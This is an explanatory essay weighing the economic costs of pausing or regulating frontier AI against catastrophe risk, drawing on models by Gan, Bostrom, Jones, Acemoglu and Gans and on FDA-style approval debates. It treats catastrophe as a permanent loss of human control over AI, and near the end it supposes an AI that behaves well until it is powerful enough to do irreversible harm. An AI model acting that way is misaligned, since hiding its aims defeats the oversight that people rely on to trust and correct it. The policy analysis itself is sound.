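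A minority of users account for most of the estimated value. Half would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. If everyone valued a month of AI at $11, the total would be about $16 billion. The researchers capped each valuation at $500, which makes the total too low, but the question was hypothetical, and people may not know what they would really accept.

The survey behind the $183 billion figure asked about losing every AI tool, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of pausing frontier development. The rise in valuations as models improve is a better clue. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average monthly valuation rose by $26.50. If better models caused all of that increase, freezing AI in July 2025 would have cost the 99 million people who already used it about $31 billion a year by March 2026.

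Some of the rise surely came from people learning to use the tools, and some may be noise, since each survey had fewer than 2,000 respondents. The average valuation fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though companies kept releasing better models. The earlier example of a 30-day wait assumed that a new model was worth an extra $10 a month to each user, but these surveys are consistent with anything from zero to well over $20. They also leave out gains to employers and science.

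### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

The calculations so far treat a delay as lost time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that uses the time for safety research and calculates what its customers give up. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, which is roughly how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

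As in Gan's other paper, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the company starts with half of its computing power in capability research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Catastrophe again means a permanent loss of control over AI, and the danger each month is:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model for a month, and it grows as models become more capable. The term k × speed is the danger of moving to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge. It reduces both dangers, halving them with each increase of 0.69. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

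Gan caps the hazard at 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from running, 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes about 5.8 halvings. Even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, counting the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main estimate, no policy can meet the cap within the permitted delay.

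Gan then finds a policy that does keep them if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the main estimate. For the first 12 months, the company stops development and puts all its computing power into safety. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that used to take half of it takes only an eighth. The company uses that eighth to follow its original 18-month path exactly a year late, and puts the rest into safety.

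| | Lowest productivity allowed for | Five-year service lost | Two-year service lost | Risk at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 13% | 100% | 8% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then a mixture | 100% | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

*From Gan. Productivity is relative to the main estimate, which is also the basis for the full-speed risk.*

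Under the 13% policy, customers get nothing for 30 months. The loss over five years is this small because the service's value grows so fast. At full speed, five years of service are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two years, so losing the first two takes away only about 7% of the total. The same outage would take away a far larger share of a three-year total. If the 18 months are really 36, customers wait four of the five years and the loss rises from 13% to 43%.

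Neither a company nor its customers seem likely to accept that. At the values Americans reported in July 2026, 30 months without any AI tools would cost American consumers about $460 billion. They could presumably reduce the loss by using open models, but Gan leaves out competitors.

The cheaper policy is more plausible. The company spends 7.5 months on safety, then divides its computing power into 21% for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. But a regulator can rely on this policy only if it knows that safety research will be at least as productive as the main estimate. With that knowledge, the 13% policy would leave a risk of only 2%. Much of the saving comes from needing a smaller margin for error, so evidence about how well safety research works would be valuable.

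### Which of Gan's inputs are judgments?

The AI Futures Project and Gan chose nearly all the important numbers in their estimates. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the number of companies and the year of permitted delay. Gan chose how computing power is divided at the start, how fast it grows and the tenfold rise in service quality.

The main estimate of safety productivity is also a judgment, though it looks precise. Nobody has observed safety research reducing the chance of a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He got this figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict oversight would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treated the oversight as a 12-month pause and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that much.

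The median AI researcher puts the risk much lower, at 5 to 10% in surveys Gan cites. Gan reruns the calculation with lower risks, but tightens the cap in proportion, so the productivity each policy needs stays the same. Customers would then give up the same 13% for a much smaller reduction in risk. If the risk at full speed is 10%, the policy would lower it to about 0.6%, a fall of about 9 percentage points instead of 67. A regulator who kept the original cap could let the company do less.

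The cap also allows more risk than it might seem to. If the hazard stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated risk is far lower because the hazard is close to the cap only near the end.

Gan reports the lost service and the risk separately and leaves open how to weigh them. He credits the full-speed company with five years of service even in the 75% of cases where a catastrophe happens, so the 13% loss would be smaller if he counted only service that customers survive to receive.

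### How slowing down can add risk

If safety research achieves nothing, going slower can make a catastrophe more likely. A slower company still has to take every step towards stronger AI models, and in Gan's analysis the danger of those steps depends on how far the company goes, not how fast. But the slower company spends more months running each dangerous model along the way.

The AI Futures Project's rule reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In Gan's version, capability research gets only 7.7%, and the 18 months become 30. If the safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company do its research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule causes most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

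A 12-month pause at the very start instead lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything. The first model is fairly safe to run, and the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause. When development restarts with its usual share of that power, the company moves through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. These results assume that hurrying doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, catching up after a pause could add risk.

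Catching up also lowers the economic cost. After that 12-month pause, the final stage arrives only about five months late. The growth calculation assumed a full year's delay throughout, so it would overstate the loss in such a case. The policy that costs customers 13% gives up this chance to catch up because it uses the extra computing power for safety instead.

### A two-year pause and the stock market

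The investor Peter McCluskey estimates how a pause would affect share prices, which follow expected profits rather than welfare, in Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026). He assumes that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI improves a fifth as fast as it otherwise would.

In his median case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later. Companies developing frontier models lose 69% of their value and chip makers lose 56%. Companies outside AI fall 12% in the first panic but are down only 0.6% a year later.

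The length of the pause hardly matters in this model. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. If the drop came mainly from lost time, the four-year pause should lower the index much more.

Most of the long-run loss seems to come from what happens after the pause. McCluskey assumes that regulators then let AI improve only half as fast as it would without rules. By 2040 the fastest-growing part of the AI industry earns $26 trillion a year, against $201 trillion without the pause. It would have passed $26 trillion in about 2034 or 2035 without the pause, so a two-year pause leaves it more than five years behind. With lighter rules that allow 75% of the progress, the first drop in the index is 24.5% instead of 27.8%. The 27.8% drop is therefore closer to the cost of lasting regulation, plus some panic, than to the cost of a two-year delay.

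He also assumes that investors in 2028 expect economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040. If they expected the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas suggest, share prices would include much less future AI profit, so a pause would lower them less. His most favourable combination of two other assumptions, in which AI matters less to growth and depends less on new training, still gives a drop of 18.9%, but it keeps the 30% growth assumption. The model also implies a loss of $840 trillion for AI companies, which is plainly unusable because the whole index is worth $72 trillion.

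### Where would the money go?

Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that if AI investment fell, the workers, money and electricity it uses would be put to other uses. He is responding to a common worry that a slowdown would sink the wider economy, because building data centres accounts for so much recent growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's finding that investment in computers and software made up 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Yglesias objects that subtracting this share to estimate growth without the investment wrongly assumes that nothing else would have changed.

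Furman made the same point in 2025. He argued that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and guessed very roughly that growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) tested the idea with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He estimates that the data centre boom has raised American output by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. His estimate is small mainly because he assumes that about three quarters of the investment goes on imports.

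If the boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth in the same model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That would be painful but far from a recession. Furman cautions that these estimates come from a single model.

AI already seems to be drawing money away from other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on commercial construction, excluding data centres and power, dropped 13% in a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a paper projecting that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of American output a year. A slowdown could therefore free a great deal of money for factories, offices and homes.

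This reply is a reason to worry less about a crash, but investing the money elsewhere wouldn't replace what better AI would have added. Furman's simulation leaves out productivity. Money that moves from a data centre to a warehouse still earns something, so the loss is the difference between the two returns. The warehouse may even be the better investment if new models would have added almost nothing to growth, but other investments couldn't make up the loss if those models would have added 10 percentage points a year.

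## Can a delay be worth its cost when catastrophe is possible?

Gan left open how to weigh the service lost to a delay against a lower risk of catastrophe. One simple rule is to wait another year as long as the reduction in risk from waiting, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the benefits lost in that year.

### The rule in lives

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose developers have an AI that will either end all these deaths or kill everyone. If they wait a year to launch it, 60 million people die in the meantime. Each percentage point by which the wait lowers the risk of killing everyone saves 82 million lives on average, so the wait breaks even if it lowers that risk by about 0.7 points.

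The 60 million deaths count as a loss from the delay only if the launch would have gone well, since otherwise those people would have died anyway. To be worthwhile, the delay must therefore cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.73 × (1 − p) percentage points, where p is the chance that launching now kills everyone.

| Risk of launching now | Cut needed to justify a year's wait | Share of the risk |
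|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.73 points | more than all of it |
| 1% | 0.73 points | 73% |
| 10% | 0.66 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 0.7% |

If the risk of catastrophe is below about 0.7%, a year's delay isn't worth it even if it makes the AI perfectly safe. If the risk is 10%, safety researchers only have to remove about a fifteenth of it during that year to make the delay worthwhile.

No AI would end all deaths on its first day. If a safe launch prevented half of them, a delay would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only half as much to be worthwhile. The rule can also mislead because it covers only the year ahead. If safety work takes three years to produce anything, a delay to allow for it fails the test in the first year, though the full three-year delay might pass easily.

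### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, has worked out a much more detailed version. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation is launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Refusing it isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. The argument has three main premises:

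- only people alive today count;
- if the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average;
- safety work makes the launch less risky as time passes.

The simplest calculation uses only the first two and compares launching now with never launching. Without a launch, people have about 40 years left on average. Launching gives them an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, where p is the risk of catastrophe, which is more than 40 unless p is above 97%.

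That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Discounting matters nearly as much, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a 3% discount rate, the long life is worth about 33 years today and the ordinary one about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%.

With the third premise, the question becomes when to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time is when the risk has fallen to:

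p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it is down to 3.4%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
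|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Best waiting times without discounting, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderately fast, because faster progress finishes the work soon and very slow progress means that waiting achieves little.

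These answers can change a lot with the other assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, for example, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again, but adding moderate risk aversion makes the best wait 4.4 years.

A bigger problem is the death rate, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 a year to match the 40 years that people have left on average. This implies about 205 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so the model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With the actual rate of 0.73%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is almost 12 years instead of eight months. Twelve years is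 somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait is still much longer than eight months.

An earlier model of the same choice, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Safer methods might not always make the world safer, because such people might respond by launching sooner.

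### The case for pausing late

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what people can, safety researchers must study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for 3.6 months, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% after that. On this schedule, nearly half of the risk disappears in the first 1.3 years.

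Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. In the model, the best pause once AGI exists is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. If people could also speed up the earlier work, the best plan for a risk of 20% or 50% would follow Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

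The case for a late pause is plausible, but its length comes almost directly from the assumed schedule of progress. Pauses of exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years appear throughout the results because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. Nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make a finished AGI safer.

The model also assumes that all the risk comes from launching a system, so studying a finished one in the laboratory is harmless. If running a dangerous system is itself risky, as in Gan's scenario, the case for pausing late holds only if developers can contain the system while they study it.

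A badly designed pause could also do harm. Bostrom gives a long list of ways, including these:

- people pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would help;
- the work moves to secret or military projects, or to less cooperative countries;
- chips and better algorithms accumulate during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when it ends;
- a temporary pause becomes permanent.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and a worldwide one would leave nowhere for development to continue. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about a moratorium on superintelligence. In Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Ord accepts that it could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race. But people might get used to a long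 moratorium, and investors might stop betting on its end. Governments could limit the accumulation of chips by restricting the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.

### Whose lives count, and who decides?

The premise that only living people count has drawn the most criticism. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk and counts Bostrom among his biggest influences, calls the attitude behind Bostrom's paper reckless in *Full speed ahead!* He objects that many people, himself included, care about future generations, and that a calculation of people's lifespans leaves those wishes out. He also guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

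Häggström's most practical objection is about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The paper doesn't discuss consent, but it does explain why people might disagree: those who are old, sick or poor gain more from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have less reason to hurry. The best launch date for the world on average may therefore be bad for billions of people, who would have no say in it.

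Bostrom has replied that the premise may be one part of a more complete ethical view and is worth studying by itself. He adds that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on people in distant centuries. The paper also argues that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out concern for ageing parents, which favours hurrying. That argument doesn't cover people who have not been born yet.

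A different objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where the risk can also stand for the share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years per person, compared with 40 without the launch, so the launch comes out ahead in the simple model. Most people would call that launch mass murder, but anyone who cares at all about the future would consider a 97% chance that everybody dies even worse, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

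Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that the later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. This distinction may help a government deciding whether to ban something, but it does less to justify a developer launching a system that it expects to have a substantial chance of killing everyone. Some launches like that are still optimal under the later models. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the version with discounting, a better life after launch and risk aversion is after 8.4 years, when the risk is still 21%.

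Giving future people even a little weight can justify a considerably longer delay. In Bostrom's basic model, with the same 50% starting risk, the best launch date is 9.4 years away, when the risk would be 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch when the risk is about 6%. Under the crude rule, if extinction is 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, a year's wait only has to cut the risk by 0.007 percentage points to be worthwhile.

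### Barnett's case against delay

Bostrom himself took that reasoning to its conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that if humanity could spread through space, extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny cut in the risk would outweigh almost any delay. Barnett argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026) that this doesn't work for AI.

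An AI that killed everyone would survive and could build its own civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing able to build one. Barnett therefore says extinction by AI would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not the loss of the whole future. He weighs those deaths against the help AI could give to billions of living people. An AI able to exterminate humanity could probably also cure ageing, so large risks and large benefits tend to come together.

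This argument holds only if an AI civilisation would have value. Barnett thinks there is no good reason to believe that only biological creatures can have experiences that matter. But even conscious AIs might want things that most people would consider worthless, and a person can reasonably prefer a future with human descendants in it.

Barnett also says that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, and that we wouldn't accept a devastating war today for the sake of such effects. That is a good reason to distrust most claims about the distant future, but a weaker reason to distrust claims about extinction, which is about as permanent as an effect can be. We still can't predict whether a future with humans would be better than one without them.

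Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point. The crude rule gives the same answers, since a one-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.7 points to be worthwhile and a ten-year delay by about 7. (He says nearly a billion people would die during the ten-year delay, but at today's rate it would be about 600 million.) So his disagreement with people who want a pause is largely about facts. He thinks the risk is very low and that a delay would barely reduce it.

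His main evidence for the second claim is that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is on the same path, since recent models have become better at doing what users want and following their rules. But experience can make a technology safer only if people survive its worst failures. A plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, and engineers can study the wreckage. Good behaviour from today's models is also weaker evidence about systems powerful enough to cure ageing.

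### What is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

The rule can also be applied in dollars. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that values a statistical life at the usual $10 million. Removing a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American output per person, about $86,000.

Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk from AI. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about how large the risk is, how soon it arrives and how well the spending works. The best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of output. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did nothing to reduce it. For comparison, Jones estimates that America gave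 up about 4% of its output at the height of the pandemic to slow a virus that killed around 0.3% of the people it infected.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. A delay that removes a tenth of it is worth $10,000 a person. The earlier estimates of lost growth can be put on the same scale by dividing them among about 340 million Americans:

| AI adds to yearly growth | Ten-year cost of a one-year delay, per American | Cut in risk worth the same amount |
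|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $11,000 | 0.11 points |
| 2.5 points | $30,000 | 0.30 points |
| 10 points | $170,000 | 1.7 points |

Someone who expects AI to add one percentage point to growth should therefore accept a year's delay for a fifteenth of the safety gain needed by someone who expects ten points. These figures leave out the lives that AI might save. Bostrom summarises earlier work by Jones as finding that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. But the value of a statistical life reflects what people pay for their own safety, and many would pay extra for their children and humanity to survive, which is a reason to tolerate less risk.

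A large budget for reducing risk also doesn't have to be spent on delay. If a safety laboratory can cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point for $1,000 a person, society should pay for that before it gives up $11,000 a person by waiting. Jones suggests funding such research with a tax on AI chips, which would probably also slow development a little.

Jones doesn't expect AI companies to slow down on their own. Each company reasons that the others will continue anyway, and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps racing even if all of them would prefer to go slower. He has in mind international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, though he thinks AI may be harder to contain because many more people could have access to it.

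### Waiting to find out

Waiting can help because researchers use the time to make AI safer, and because people learn how dangerous AI was all along. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model and finds that they sometimes lengthen the best wait and sometimes shorten it. In one scenario, the average wait rises from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the average wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years because systems that pass can launch early, and the average risk rises slightly. People are better off with the tests in both scenarios, which is a reason to tie a pause to test results instead of a fixed date.

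Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the value of finding out for an economy with many industries. Each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have switched may then be unable to go back, as schools might be if students already depended on chatbots. An industry should switch when:

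gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The loss is everything the industry would lose from then on if it were stuck. In the main example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the gain has to exceed 0.5% of the loss. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40, so more industries should switch over time.

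If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last industries switch after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8%, they take almost 60. Faster progress delays these industries because the harm grows with the technology's power and never ends for industries that are stuck with it, while waiting a few years gives up only a small part of an enormous future gain. By the same formula, the safest industries should start sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of 18.

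These waits are long partly because people lose little by waiting at first. The new technology starts out no better than the old one and pulls ahead by only 0.6 to 1.8% a year. An AI that was already much more productive would justify switching sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest keeping the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until more is known.

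In their model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where only use reveals the harm. For example, suppose an AI tool would bring $1 billion of benefits a year if everyone used it, but has a one in four chance of also causing $4 billion of harm a year. Using it at half scale halves both amounts. If only use can reveal the harm, it also halves the chance of discovering it.

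| How people learn, and whether they can stop | Use it everywhere now | Use it at half scale | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From use, and they can stop | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
| From use, but they can't stop | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| In a laboratory, and they can stop | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| In a laboratory, but they can't stop | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

*Expected net benefit over two years, in billions of dollars, without discounting.*

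If people can discover a tool's harms only by using it, and can stop using it, they should adopt it everywhere at once, because they would learn nothing by waiting. If a laboratory can find the harms and use can't be undone, they should wait. If people can discover the harms only through use and can't undo that use, a limited trial is best.

Gans points out that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary life, as many medicines do, but badly when the harm comes from how people react over time. A test of a new social media algorithm might find nothing wrong, even if the algorithm changes people's habits once millions use it. For harms like that, a long review before release may delay the benefits without revealing the problem.

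Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people survive and can respond to, whereas nobody would be left to learn from extinction. People can learn about that risk from wide use of an AI only if smaller failures of the same kind come first and somebody recognises them. In that case, a limited release may be worth more than another year in the laboratory. But if an AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible harm, years of trouble-free use would be weak evidence that it was safe.

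## Do estimates modelled on drug approval mislead about AI?

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government might vet AI models that could create security vulnerabilities. Companies would release these models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

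*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article written in reply, warns that such a rule would repeat the FDA's harms "across the entire economy". It cites the beta-blocker deaths and the invisible graveyard, and says that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, but it doesn't estimate that harm.

The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted Hassett's idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order Trump signed in June made vetting voluntary. In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The Cato Institute replied that the government already had "a licensing system in disguise", since it had just forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable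 5. Cato dislikes the FDA's approach but thought the disguised system was worse in some ways, because nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also wants FDA-style approval for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about a billion dollars on computing and infrastructure roughly every 16 days. For a company that size, the months of waiting for approval would probably matter more than the expense, but few start-ups could pay it.

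### Would reviewing AI be like reviewing drugs?

Hassett asked for proof of safety, as the 1938 drug law did, but Peltzman estimated the cost of the stricter 1962 amendments. Peltzman's figures would therefore probably overstate the cost of a 30-day safety check even if AI models were just like drugs.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants stricter regulation, argues that AI companies should have to show both that their products are safe and that they work. This would cost more than requiring proof of safety alone, but it would also produce evidence about benefits, which is badly needed for estimating the costs of delay.

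The reply to Hassett contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". But most of that time goes to research and trials, and the FDA's own review takes about ten months. Even so, ten months is a small part of a drug's life on the market and most of the useful life of an AI model.

A rule that delayed a single model by ten months would deprive people of most of what that model could have added. If the rule delayed every model by ten months, people would always be using models ten months older than they could have had. At the pace of progress in the experiment that Hua cites, that lag would make assigned tasks take about 7% longer.

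A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas companies keep changing their AI systems. If every update needed a new review, even a short waiting period could be very expensive.

The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, but nobody knows everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style approval suits finished applications better than the models they are built on. The reply to Hassett is right that holding back a whole model delays all its uses, but a rule can often hold back only the dangerous ones. For example, programmers could use Fable 5 while its safeguards still sent most biology questions to an older model. Multiplying the value of every use by the length of the delay would have greatly overstated the cost of the delay.

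Cancer trials can measure success by how many patients are still alive. General-purpose AI has no such agreed measure, and its makers rarely promise anything specific enough to test, so economists have nothing like the survival curves that Philipson and colleagues used to value three drugs. It is also harder to predict how long a review will take, because reviewers who haven't agreed on what counts as safe can always ask for another test. The June order avoids this by setting a 30-day limit.

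Most of a drug's side effects fall on the person who takes it. The AIDS patients who protested at the FDA wanted to take that risk themselves. With AI, an employer may choose the software while a job applicant suffers from its mistakes, perhaps without knowing that anyone used it. Consumer surplus measures only the buyer's gain, so it can be positive even when society loses. It also omits benefits to other people, such as bank customers whose accounts are safer because the bank's engineers have a better model.

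Foreign drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, but Americans can download a foreign open-weight model without any regulator's approval. Krishnan argued that heavy regulation could weaken America's lead over China, according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). If a safety rule delays American models and Americans switch to Chinese ones, they lose less from the delay, but the rule also prevents less harm. An estimate that counts what American companies lose from this switching should also count the benefit users get from the foreign models.

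### Reasons an estimate may be too high

An estimate of a rule's cost will be too high if it relies on an optimistic forecast of what would have happened without the rule. Growth forecasts for AI differ enough to change the estimated cost of a one-year delay about 400-fold. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic, or wrong in both directions at once, as RAND's early scenario for self-driving cars was. Researchers can find such errors by checking old forecasts against later events, or by looking at when a product reached a country without the rule, such as India for Meta's assistant.

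Philipson's $10 trillion figure for medical products uses their average value instead of their marginal value. Doing the same for AI also overstates the cost of a delay if people can keep using an older model. Hua, for example, found no clear fall in merged work when programmers lost only the newest model. Researchers could measure the marginal value directly by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of a group and leaving the rest with the old one.

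Some estimates leave out the harm that a delay prevents. That is fine for an estimate of gross cost, but people often quote these figures as the net cost. Suppose a rule delays ten models that would each have brought $1 billion of benefits during the wait, and stops one of them from causing $8 billion of damage. The gross cost is $10 billion and the net cost is $2 billion. The omission matters little for products that seldom do serious harm. Regulators could find out how much it matters for other products by recording what reviewers find and fix before release, and by comparing incidents involving reviewed products with those involving similar products that nobody reviewed.

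People who have to pay for a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) describes a study by Hart Hodges of cost forecasts, mainly from industry, for twelve environmental and workplace rules. All twelve forecasts were higher than the costs recorded later, and eleven were more than twice as high.

But companies can also gain from a rule. The chemical company DuPont may have welcomed a ban on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, because it held patents on substitutes. A large AI developer could similarly play down the cost of a review that its smaller rivals can't afford. Readers therefore have reason to check who would gain from a rule as well as who paid for the estimate.

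### Do regulators overestimate costs?

Governments also make mistakes when they forecast the cost of their own rules. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, most of them about pollution or safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

Agencies were better at forecasting the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. For federal environmental and workplace safety rules, these forecasts were too low about as often as too high. The agencies more often misjudged how much change a rule would produce. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, but only half comply. The total cost is $10 million instead of $20 million, but the rule also removes only about half as much pollution.

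New technology can also lower the cost. An earlier version of the study (1999) describes limits on sulphur dioxide from American power stations. Industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but companies later traded permits for about $150. One reason was that the cleaning equipment removed about 95% of the gas, rather than the 80 to 85% analysts had expected. The three economists think a delay before enforcement can give industry time to find such savings, so a rule enforced immediately might cost about as much as companies predict.

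Postponing the EU's AI Act might reduce the cost of complying with it, if companies use the time to develop cheaper methods. That is a reason to doubt the claim in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by the technology trade group ACT, that a later deadline doesn't reduce the cost. But savings aren't guaranteed, since an American rule on vehicle inspections cost more than expected even after a long delay.

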